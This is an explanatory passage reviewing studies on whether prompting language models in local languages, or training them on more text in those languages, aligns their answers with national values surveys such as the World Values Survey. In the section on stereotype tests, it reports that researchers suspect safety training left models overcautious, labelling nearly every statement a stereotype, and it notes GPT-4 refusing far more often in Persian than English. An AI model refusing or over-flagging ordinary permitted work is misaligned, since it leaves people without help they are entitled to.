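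When the prompt didn't name a country, the researchers told the models to answer as a human. Without that instruction, models sometimes answered as machines. GPT-4, for example, at times rated leisure not at all important because an AI doesn't need any.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' answers to 23 of the WVS questions with each country's average answers. The table arranges their results, averaged over the ten models, by the four kinds of prompt. The averages in the last row are not from their paper.

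| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
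| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Asking in the local language without naming the country raises the average correlation by 0.09, and naming the country in an English prompt raises it by 0.17. Once the prompt names the country, the local language adds only 0.02. It helps in five countries and hurts in the other five.

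The gains from prompting in a language also aren't limited to the people who speak it. Persian prompts matched Iranians at 0.30, but Arabic prompts matched them at 0.36 and Hindi prompts at 0.37. Hindi prompts matched Russians far better than Russian prompts did (0.41 against 0.23), and matched Chinese respondents slightly better than Chinese prompts did. Only Arabic, Dutch and English prompts matched their own country better than prompts in any other language did. Switching to Hindi or Arabic seems to bring the models' answers closer to several non-Western publics at once by weakening their Western defaults, rather than by bringing out the values in Hindi or Arabic text.

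Country names can be just as imprecise. An English prompt asking for an Arab person's answers produced a match of 0.57 with Indians' answers, compared with only 0.20 for one asking for an Indian person's answers. Some of the models' default answers hardly changed. Across all the prompts meant to represent India, the models gave homosexuality an average justifiability rating of 8.2 out of 10, while Indians rated it at 2.7.

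The researchers also checked, for each question separately, whether the models' answers differed between countries in the way people's answers do. The match was worse when the models were asked in the local language.

| Prompt | WVS questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

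One plausible reason is that English prompts differ only in the country's name, while prompts in local languages also differ in wording. The German survey, for instance, describes casual sex as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Models may react to such differences in ways that people don't. Refusals also varied by language. When told to answer as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but only 36% of the time in Persian.

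### Why one study found that language helps

Liu and colleagues, who compared models with the WVS in 66 countries, found more benefit from prompting in the local language. They tested this with eight models and eight languages in ten countries where the WVS had used a single language. Switching from English to the local language improved the match with the survey in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Some prompts didn't name the country, some did, and some also gave the model five examples of how the country's people had answered other questions.

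The next table averages their scores for eight of the ten countries: China, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Argentina and Chile.

| | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5 only | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.896 |

For the average model, asking in the local language improves the match with local values about as much as naming the country does, and doing both works better than doing either alone. This is the best evidence that asking in the local language brings out local values.

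Part of the disagreement with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté comes from the choice of models. GPT-5, which had the highest average score in the 66-country comparison, gained more than twice as much from the country's name as from the local language. When the country was named, using the local language added only 0.004, nearly all of it from Japan and Vietnam. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gained more from the language than from the name.

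But the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested a version of DeepSeek-V3. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, DeepSeek-V3 tracked differences between countries on the WVS questions much better with an English prompt that named the country (0.48) than with a local-language prompt that didn't (0.22).

The task seems to matter more. Liu and colleagues asked for estimates of public opinion, and their prompt without a country asked how "humans" might respond. A model asked this question in Vietnamese could reasonably take it to be about Vietnamese people, so using the language would have much of the effect of naming the country. The other studies that varied only the language asked the model for a single answer, either its own or a human's.

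The difference in scoring could also matter, because Liu and colleagues' distance measure depends on how closely a model matches the overall level of people's answers, and a correlation doesn't. But *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* also measured distance and found almost no benefit from language alone, which suggests that the difference in task matters more. It also found that three of its four models did best when they had to predict someone else's answer.

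Liu and colleagues prompted the models in English without naming a country, so they used each model's single set of estimates for all 66 countries. Their high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia therefore don't help to settle whether asking in the local language brings out local values.

### Advice on family and career

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, instead examined the advice chatbots give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should move abroad. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

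With the country named in both cases, switching from English to the local language had these effects on the average rating:

| Model | Change in rating | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 | 3.4% |

Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist, and Gemini's slightly more individualist. If the local language gave models access to the values in its text, they should shift in the same direction, since they probably learned from much of the same web text. But the differences are small. With three models tested, a common correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. Gemini's result misses that threshold, and Claude's barely reaches it, if at all.

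The audit's main finding is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap in Nigeria. That figure is less reliable than the comparison between languages, because the survey questions the audit lists as benchmarks don't match their labels. It lists Q31 as a measure of obedience and Q45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce. In Wave 7 of the WVS, Q31 is about whether men make better business executives than women, and the divorce question is Q185. Q75, the benchmark for women's careers after marriage, is about confidence in universities. Unless these numbers are misprints, Jeripity Venkata compared advice about marriage and work with opinions on other subjects. The comparison between languages isn't affected, because it doesn't use the survey.

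### Languages with little text

If more digital text in a language helps models reflect its speakers' values, asking in the local language should help least for languages with the least text. The few relevant results don't show this pattern.

Hindi, the only language below the 0.1% line in the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, had the largest gains of the ten. Switching from English to Hindi raised the correlation with Indians' answers by 0.28 when the prompt named no country and by 0.13 when it did. Kazemi and colleagues list web shares for eight of the ten languages, all except Arabic and Dutch. Across those eight, the gain from switching language when the prompt names the country correlates at −0.61 with the logarithm of web share. The text-volume view predicts the opposite, but with only eight languages the 95% range is wide, from about −0.92 to 0.17.

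The results from Liu and colleagues show no clear pattern either. When the prompt named the country, using the local language added 0.025 for Vietnam and 0.024 for China. It added only 0.010 for Argentina and 0.003 for Chile, although Spanish has about five times the web share of Vietnamese or Chinese. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish prompts bring out the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries. Korean, which has less web text than any of these languages, added only 0.004.

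Hindi's large gain is also weak evidence that the models learned Indians' values from Hindi text. In English, with no country named, the models' answers had almost no relation to Indians' answers, so Hindi prompts had plenty of room to improve the match, while German prompts had hardly any. Answers to Arabic prompts matched Indians' answers slightly better than answers to Hindi prompts did (0.28 against 0.25), which the amount of Hindi text can't explain. Even when prompts used the local language and named the country, India had the lowest correlation of the ten countries.

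Hindi is a poor substitute for Hausa because it has 400 times Hausa's web share and far more speakers. None of these studies compares English and Hausa prompts that both name Nigeria. The Nigerian prompts in the audit of advice were all in English. Vicario and colleagues' method includes questions in both English and the languages of Nigeria's survey. Their data could therefore show whether asking in Hausa without naming the country brings answers closer to Nigerians', but not how much difference Hausa makes when the prompt also names Nigeria.

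The high error rate for Hausa in Kazemi and colleagues' study could therefore have different explanations. If GPT-4o would have made fewer errors when asked about the same people in English, some of its errors came from its difficulty with Hausa. Afolabi and colleagues found that models lost accuracy in this way on factual questions, though the best models lost hardly any. If GPT-4o would have made just as many errors in English, it either had too little information about Hausa speakers' values or didn't use the information it had, and asking in Hausa didn't help.

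## Whether adding text in a language changes the values a model expresses

Comparisons between languages can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of other differences between places like Germany and northern Nigeria, such as wealth and how close people's values are to American ones. An experiment could isolate the effect of text by training a copy of a model on extra Hausa text, then giving the original and the copy the same survey questions. Those other differences would be the same for both models, as would the translations and scoring rule. If the copy's answers were closer to those of Hausa speakers than the original's were, the extra training would be the likely cause.

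Even if the training helped, the reason could still be unclear. Any further training can shift a model's answers, even if the text is unrelated to the survey, so the experiment also needs a copy of the model trained on the same amount of text in another language. The researchers should also compare the model's answers with those of other populations, because its answers can move closer to those of Hausa speakers simply by becoming less American. To learn about the effect of the amount of text, they have to keep the kind of text the same.

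### Adding Arabic to Llama 2

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 chat model with AceGPT, a model of the same size that other researchers had built by training Llama 2 further on Arabic and English. This was an early comparison, and both models are now old.

They selected 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans from the WVS, paired so that both members of a pair had the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The models answered 30 questions as each of these people, in English and in Arabic. A model got full credit for giving the person's own answer and partial credit for a near miss on an ordered scale:

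credit = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

The researchers left out every question that both members of a pair had answered the same way, so that the score would measure whether a model could tell the two countries apart. The changes in the last column are calculated from the researchers' scores.

| People and prompt language | Llama 2 | AceGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
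| Egyptians, in Arabic | 44.67 | 49.49 | +4.82 |
| Egyptians, in English | 47.95 | 46.15 | −1.80 |
| Americans, in English | 63.90 | 54.55 | −9.35 |
| Americans, in Arabic | 62.29 | 51.12 | −11.17 |

In Arabic, AceGPT matched Egyptians better than Llama 2 did, as the text-volume view predicts. But its match with Americans fell by about twice as much as its match with Egyptians rose, so its answers seem to have moved away from Americans' answers more than toward Egyptians'. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the model lost some of its knowledge about the United States.

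The added Arabic looks more effective when measured by exact matches. These rose for Egyptians in both languages, and AceGPT was the only one of the study's four models to match more Egyptians' answers (29.7%) than Americans' (27.7%). But the two figures aren't independent, because the members of a pair disagree on every remaining question. A model that gives both the same answer can match only one of them.

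The added text wasn't the only difference between the models. According to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), this version of AceGPT was further trained on 10 billion tokens and then on more than 360,000 sample instructions. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) reports that AceGPT's developers also adapted it to Arabic values and culture using reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's ratings guide the training. The developers were therefore aiming directly at the result that AlKhamissi and colleagues measured.

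It is also unclear which version of Llama 2 AceGPT started from. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe AceGPT as a further-trained version of Llama 2's chat model, whereas *Arabic Stable LM* and *ALLaM* (2024) describe it as built on Llama 2 itself. If its developers started from the base model, AceGPT never had Meta's post-training, which Ryan and colleagues found had moved Llama 2 towards American opinion. That could make AceGPT's views less American even if the Arabic text had no effect.

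Comparisons with the other two models don't clearly show that more Arabic text helps either. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained mainly on English, scored 50.15 for Egyptians when asked in Arabic, slightly above AceGPT, but had fewer exact matches. mT0-XXL, whose training data were more evenly divided between languages, scored 46.69. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that covering many languages leaves a model of fixed size with less room for each.

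Egypt may also be a hard case, because Arabic text comes from many countries. In the web text that Sahu and colleagues labelled, Egypt accounted for only 19% of the Arabic passages with cultural content that they could link to a place, while Ethiopia accounted for 73% of the Amharic ones. Adding Amharic text should therefore give a model more information about Ethiopians than adding the same amount of Arabic text gives it about Egyptians.

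### Larger and smaller amounts of the same text

Researchers can test whether the amount of text matters by training copies of a model on smaller and larger samples from the same source. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) did this in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* with mT5, a small multilingual model from Google. They trained copies on 2,000 sentences of Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, and trained others on 10,000 sentences from the Bible or the Quran. Before and after training, they tested the model in 13 languages by having it choose one of two words to fill the gap in each of 237 statements based on the World Values Survey (WVS), such as "It is ___ to do interesting work".

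Adding even 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the answers, depending on the source of the text and the languages. Adding 10,000 sentences usually changed more answers, though it sometimes changed fewer in German. The amount of text affected how many answers changed more than its language or source did.

But the changes often moved the model's answers further from those of the people who speak the language. The researchers compared the answers with surveys from four countries. The table shows how the rank correlation with each country's survey changed when they asked in that country's language, averaged over the four training languages.

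| Language and country | After Bible text | After Quran text |
|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

The model's German answers became more like Germans' answers after training on scripture in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian. The values in that text seem unlikely to have caused this. Choenni and colleagues also traced changed answers back to the training sentences that had influenced them most. When training in different languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of those sentences were translations of each other. The researchers conclude that the meaning of the added text may not be the main cause. The training may have disturbed answers that the model had only a slight preference for.

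This is weak evidence against the text-volume view because none of the four countries mainly speaks a language that the researchers added. The results therefore don't show whether adding Persian text brought the model's Persian answers closer to Iranians' views. The researchers also added very little text. At 25 words a sentence, 10,000 sentences contain 250,000 words, or less than 0.2% of the Hausa text in HPLT 2.0.

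Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, used much more text but tested knowledge of stereotypes rather than values. They asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. Answering correctly requires knowing what people in a country commonly say about others, not sharing their views. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 on increasing numbers of general chatbot dialogues unrelated to stereotypes. They tested it on Dutch stereotypes after Dutch training and on American ones after English training. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

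| Training dialogues | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| 50,000 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| 100,000 | 0.390 | 0.348 |
| 200,000 | 0.391 | 0.401 |
| 400,000 | 0.381 | not tested |

The Dutch score rose by at most 0.02, while the English score rose by 0.13. Llama had already been trained on far more English than Dutch, so if a shortage of local text had been limiting the scores, Dutch should have gained more.

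Spliethöver and colleagues have a more plausible explanation. Before the extra training, the models labelled nearly everything a stereotype. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the models overcautious, especially in English, and that further training of any kind removed some of this caution. Another of their results supports this explanation. Llama's score rose from 0.272 to 0.355 without any extra training when they asked about American stereotypes in Dutch instead of English.

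The Dutch dialogues also contained few, if any, Dutch opinions, because they were recreations of English dialogues that an OpenAI model had generated. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of training a model on more Dutch text that says little about Dutch people.

Sahu and colleagues ran a similar test with about 475,000 examples they had selected for their cultural content. They used these to train a small multilingual model that had already been through post-training. Its accuracy at judging behaviour by local norms rose by 0.2 percentage points, its accuracy on everyday cultural facts fell by 0.8 and its score in mathematics fell by 5. They call the cultural results disappointing and note that other researchers had more success with data written for the purpose. Most of the examples came from translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so the data in the other languages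 again included little that their own speakers had written.

None of these experiments increased the amount of ordinary text in a language from millions of words to billions and then compared the model with that language's speakers. This would be hard to do for Hausa, because even at three tokens per word, all the Hausa text in HPLT 2.0 comes to less than a twentieth of the tokens used in AceGPT's further training.

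### Changing the text but not the amount

In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked which properties of a text collection make a model better at cultural tasks. They trained versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek on 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, one at a time, using at most 30,000 examples from each. The datasets included news, Wikipedia, exam questions and social media. They then tested the models' cultural knowledge, norms and values, partly with questions from the WVS and Hofstede's module.

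Before training, the researchers measured how varied each dataset's vocabulary was, how repetitive the text was, how similar its examples were in meaning, and how clearly the examples fell into groups. They combined these measurements into three main components for each language. The first mostly reflects similarity of meaning, the second mostly reflects variety of wording, and what the third reflects differs by language.

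No component predicted cultural scores in every case. On Hofstede's questions in Japanese, Llama's scores rose with variety of wording (correlation 0.73), but DeepSeek's were more closely related to the first component. Even the strong correlations could be partly due to chance. Testing three components on three models and 13 Arabic tests gives 117 correlations for Arabic alone, and about six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

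In a better-controlled test, the researchers took equal numbers of examples, usually about 2,000, from the top and bottom of a component's range and compared each set with a random selection. For the third Arabic component, the top examples did better than random ones in 9 of 15 comparisons, but the bottom examples also did better in 8 of 15. If both extremes help, the component is a poor guide to choosing text.

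The same text could also have opposite effects on different models. One selection from CIDAR, a set of culturally relevant Arabic instructions, gave DeepSeek its largest improvement in Arabic and Llama its largest decline. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of adding Arabic text from the amount of text alone. But Masoud and colleagues measured how the text was written, not whose opinions it expressed, and they controlled for the amount of text rather than studying its effect.

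### Text that doesn't carry its speakers' values

Text in Hausa can express the opinions of people who don't speak it. If someone machine-translates an American article about divorce, the web gains more Hausa text, but the opinions in it are still American. In 2024, Thompson and colleagues reported that much of the web text in languages with few resources is machine-translated. Developers sometimes add translated text deliberately. *ALLaM* reports that Jais, a prominent Arabic model, learned from a mixture of original and translated Arabic.

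Some collections contain little usable text. In 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from multilingual web collections and found several for smaller languages with no usable sentences. The mislabelled Bosnian documents and the biblical websites that Oepen and colleagues found in HPLT 3.0 are newer examples of similar problems.

#### Western subjects in Arabic

Text that people write in their own language can also be about other places. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) compared six collections of Arabic text that developers commonly use for pretraining, by building a simple word-counting model from each and measuring how strongly it favoured Western names and things over Arab ones. Arabic Wikipedia produced the strongest Western bias, largely because so many of its articles are about Western subjects, followed by international news and then text from web crawls. Tweets produced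 some of the weakest.

Developers often treat Wikipedia as some of their best text. If they add more of it to improve a model's Arabic, they may also add more Western content than tweets would. The study suggests that some of the Western material in web crawls comes from translated English text. It also found that Arabic sentences with an English-like structure made models lean further towards Western answers.

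A follow-up study, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), shows that even plenty of text about the right subjects may not be enough. It tested models in Arabic and English on 58,086 names and other items from Arab and Western culture. The models' performance differed less between the two cultures in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, they had trouble even with some items that appear very often in pretraining text, because the same word has several meanings. Amal, for example, is both a name and the ordinary word for hope, and Arabic has no capital letters to mark the name. Words that also occur in other languages written in Arabic script caused similar trouble.

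Naous and Xu trace the problem partly to tokenizers, which tend to give a frequent word a single token regardless of its meaning. Giving the tokenizer a larger Arabic vocabulary made the problem worse. More Arabic text wouldn't necessarily help with such words, although the tests measured how well models recognise names and things rather than what values they express.

#### People who write and people who don't

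Extra text helps much less when the people who write online are younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole, as they often are. Suppose that a fifth of a language's speakers write all its web text and average 5 on whether divorce is justifiable, while the rest average 2. The population average is then 2.6. If a model estimated it by averaging the opinions in separate texts, its typical error would be:

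error = √(difference between writers and population² + spread of opinions² ÷ number of texts)

With a spread of 2.5 points, the errors are as follows.

| Number of texts | Writers are typical of the population | Writers average 5, population 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.40 |

Having a hundred times as much text removes 90% of the error in the first case and about 5% in the second. Real models do more than average opinions. A model that had learned from English sources that most Nigerians disapprove of divorce could partly correct for which Hausa speakers write the Hausa text, but the correction would come from the English text.

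Differences within a population are large enough for this to matter. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their estimates of a community's values changed when they restricted the sample to certain groups. Models asked to imitate members of these communities also reflected the values of some groups more than others. The study doesn't examine who writes web text, so it supports only part of the argument.

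AlKhamissi and colleagues expected models to match the values of people with little presence online less closely, such as working-class people in Aswan, in the south of Egypt. Across their four models and both countries, the match was closer for people of higher social class and those with more education. But it was also closer for older people than for younger ones, the reverse of what we would expect if young people's writing dominated the training text.

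In some places, people share plenty of opinions outside web pages, so web share doesn't include them. Kazemi and colleagues note that media outlets in low-resource settings often collect their audience's views by text or voice message instead of in comment sections. They recommend that developers also use radio and oral traditions.

### Censorship and the Mandarin result

Kazemi and colleagues blame the high error rate for Mandarin on the quality of Chinese web text. The Chinese government blocks some foreign sites, deletes sensitive posts, publishes propaganda and frightens people into censoring themselves. Much ordinary conversation takes place on WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share their data with outside developers. The text available to a company like OpenAI therefore includes a lot of state media and spam.

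Their best evidence is a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts, which compared two Chinese-language online encyclopedias. Baidu Baike is heavily censored, while Chinese Wikipedia is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. Yang and Roberts trained *word embeddings* on each, which represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it and so show which words are associated in a text. Democracy, elections and collective action had more negative associations in the embeddings from Baidu Baike than in those from Chinese Wikipedia. Both encyclopedias are in the same language, so this is good evidence that the source of a text can change what a model learns from it.

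It doesn't show that censorship caused the errors in Mandarin. The Chinese version of the WVS left out questions on elections, so GPT-4o's errors can't have come from that subject, which is one of those on which the two encyclopedias differ. Chinese respondents have also lived with state media all their lives, so a model trained on censored text could match their answers to political questions better than one trained on uncensored text.

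The evidence about GPT-4o's training data is limited. Kazemi and colleagues cite a report that, apart from spam and pornography, the prominent Chinese phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary include "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". They take this as a sign that much of its Chinese training text came from state media. But the second phrase is the country's official name, and a model's vocabulary is only indirect evidence of what it was trained on.

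Two other findings suggest that something besides censorship was involved. Indonesian had an equally high error rate, and the researchers don't offer a similar explanation for Indonesian. When Haslett and colleagues compared newer models with Chinese respondents, much of the gap concerned homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. A general lean towards Western values explains those differences more easily than political censorship does.

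Spam and state media may still help explain why Mandarin did worse than Hindi relative to its web share. The same report found no such pollution in GPT-4o's Hindi vocabulary, which seems to come mainly from news articles and other clean text. Chinese has 30 times Hindi's web share, but a model may learn more about Indians from a page of Hindi news than about the Chinese from a page of gambling advertisements. Kazemi and colleagues mainly attributed Hindi's result to English text about India, and both explanations could be true.

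### Why volume could still predict alignment

Defenders of the text-volume view can accept nearly all of this. Machine translation, mislabelled pages and scripture make up the largest share of the collected text in languages that have little other text. Languages with less text therefore tend to have worse text too, so web share would predict value alignment even if only text quality affected it.

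The logarithmic scale makes this reply stronger. If some fraction of the text in a language is useful, then:

log(useful text) = log(all text) + log(useful fraction)

Suppose that 90% of German text and 10% of Hausa text is useful. German starts 4.7 tenfold steps ahead of Hausa, and the difference in quality widens the gap to about 5.7. If the percentages were reversed, German would still be far ahead. But quality could easily change the order of languages with similar amounts of text. If only 40% of Chinese text were useful, Chinese would fall below Greek on this measure, although it has more than twice Greek's web share. So the reply works for the contrast between German and Hausa, but not for exceptions like Chinese.

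The formula also assumes that bad text is useless but not harmful. That is probably true of garbled pages, but translated opinions could do harm, because a model that learns from them may attribute American views to Hausa speakers. If so, the proportion of translated text matters as well as the amount of original text, and collecting more of the same mixture won't correct the error.

A developer could increase Hausa's share of web text a hundredfold by translating millions of English pages, without adding anything written by Hausa speakers. If the amount of text itself improves alignment, training on these pages should move the model's answers towards those of Hausa speakers. If web share predicts alignment only because languages with more web text usually have more text written by their own speakers, the model would probably become more fluent in Hausa while its answers about divorce stayed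 the same or became more American.
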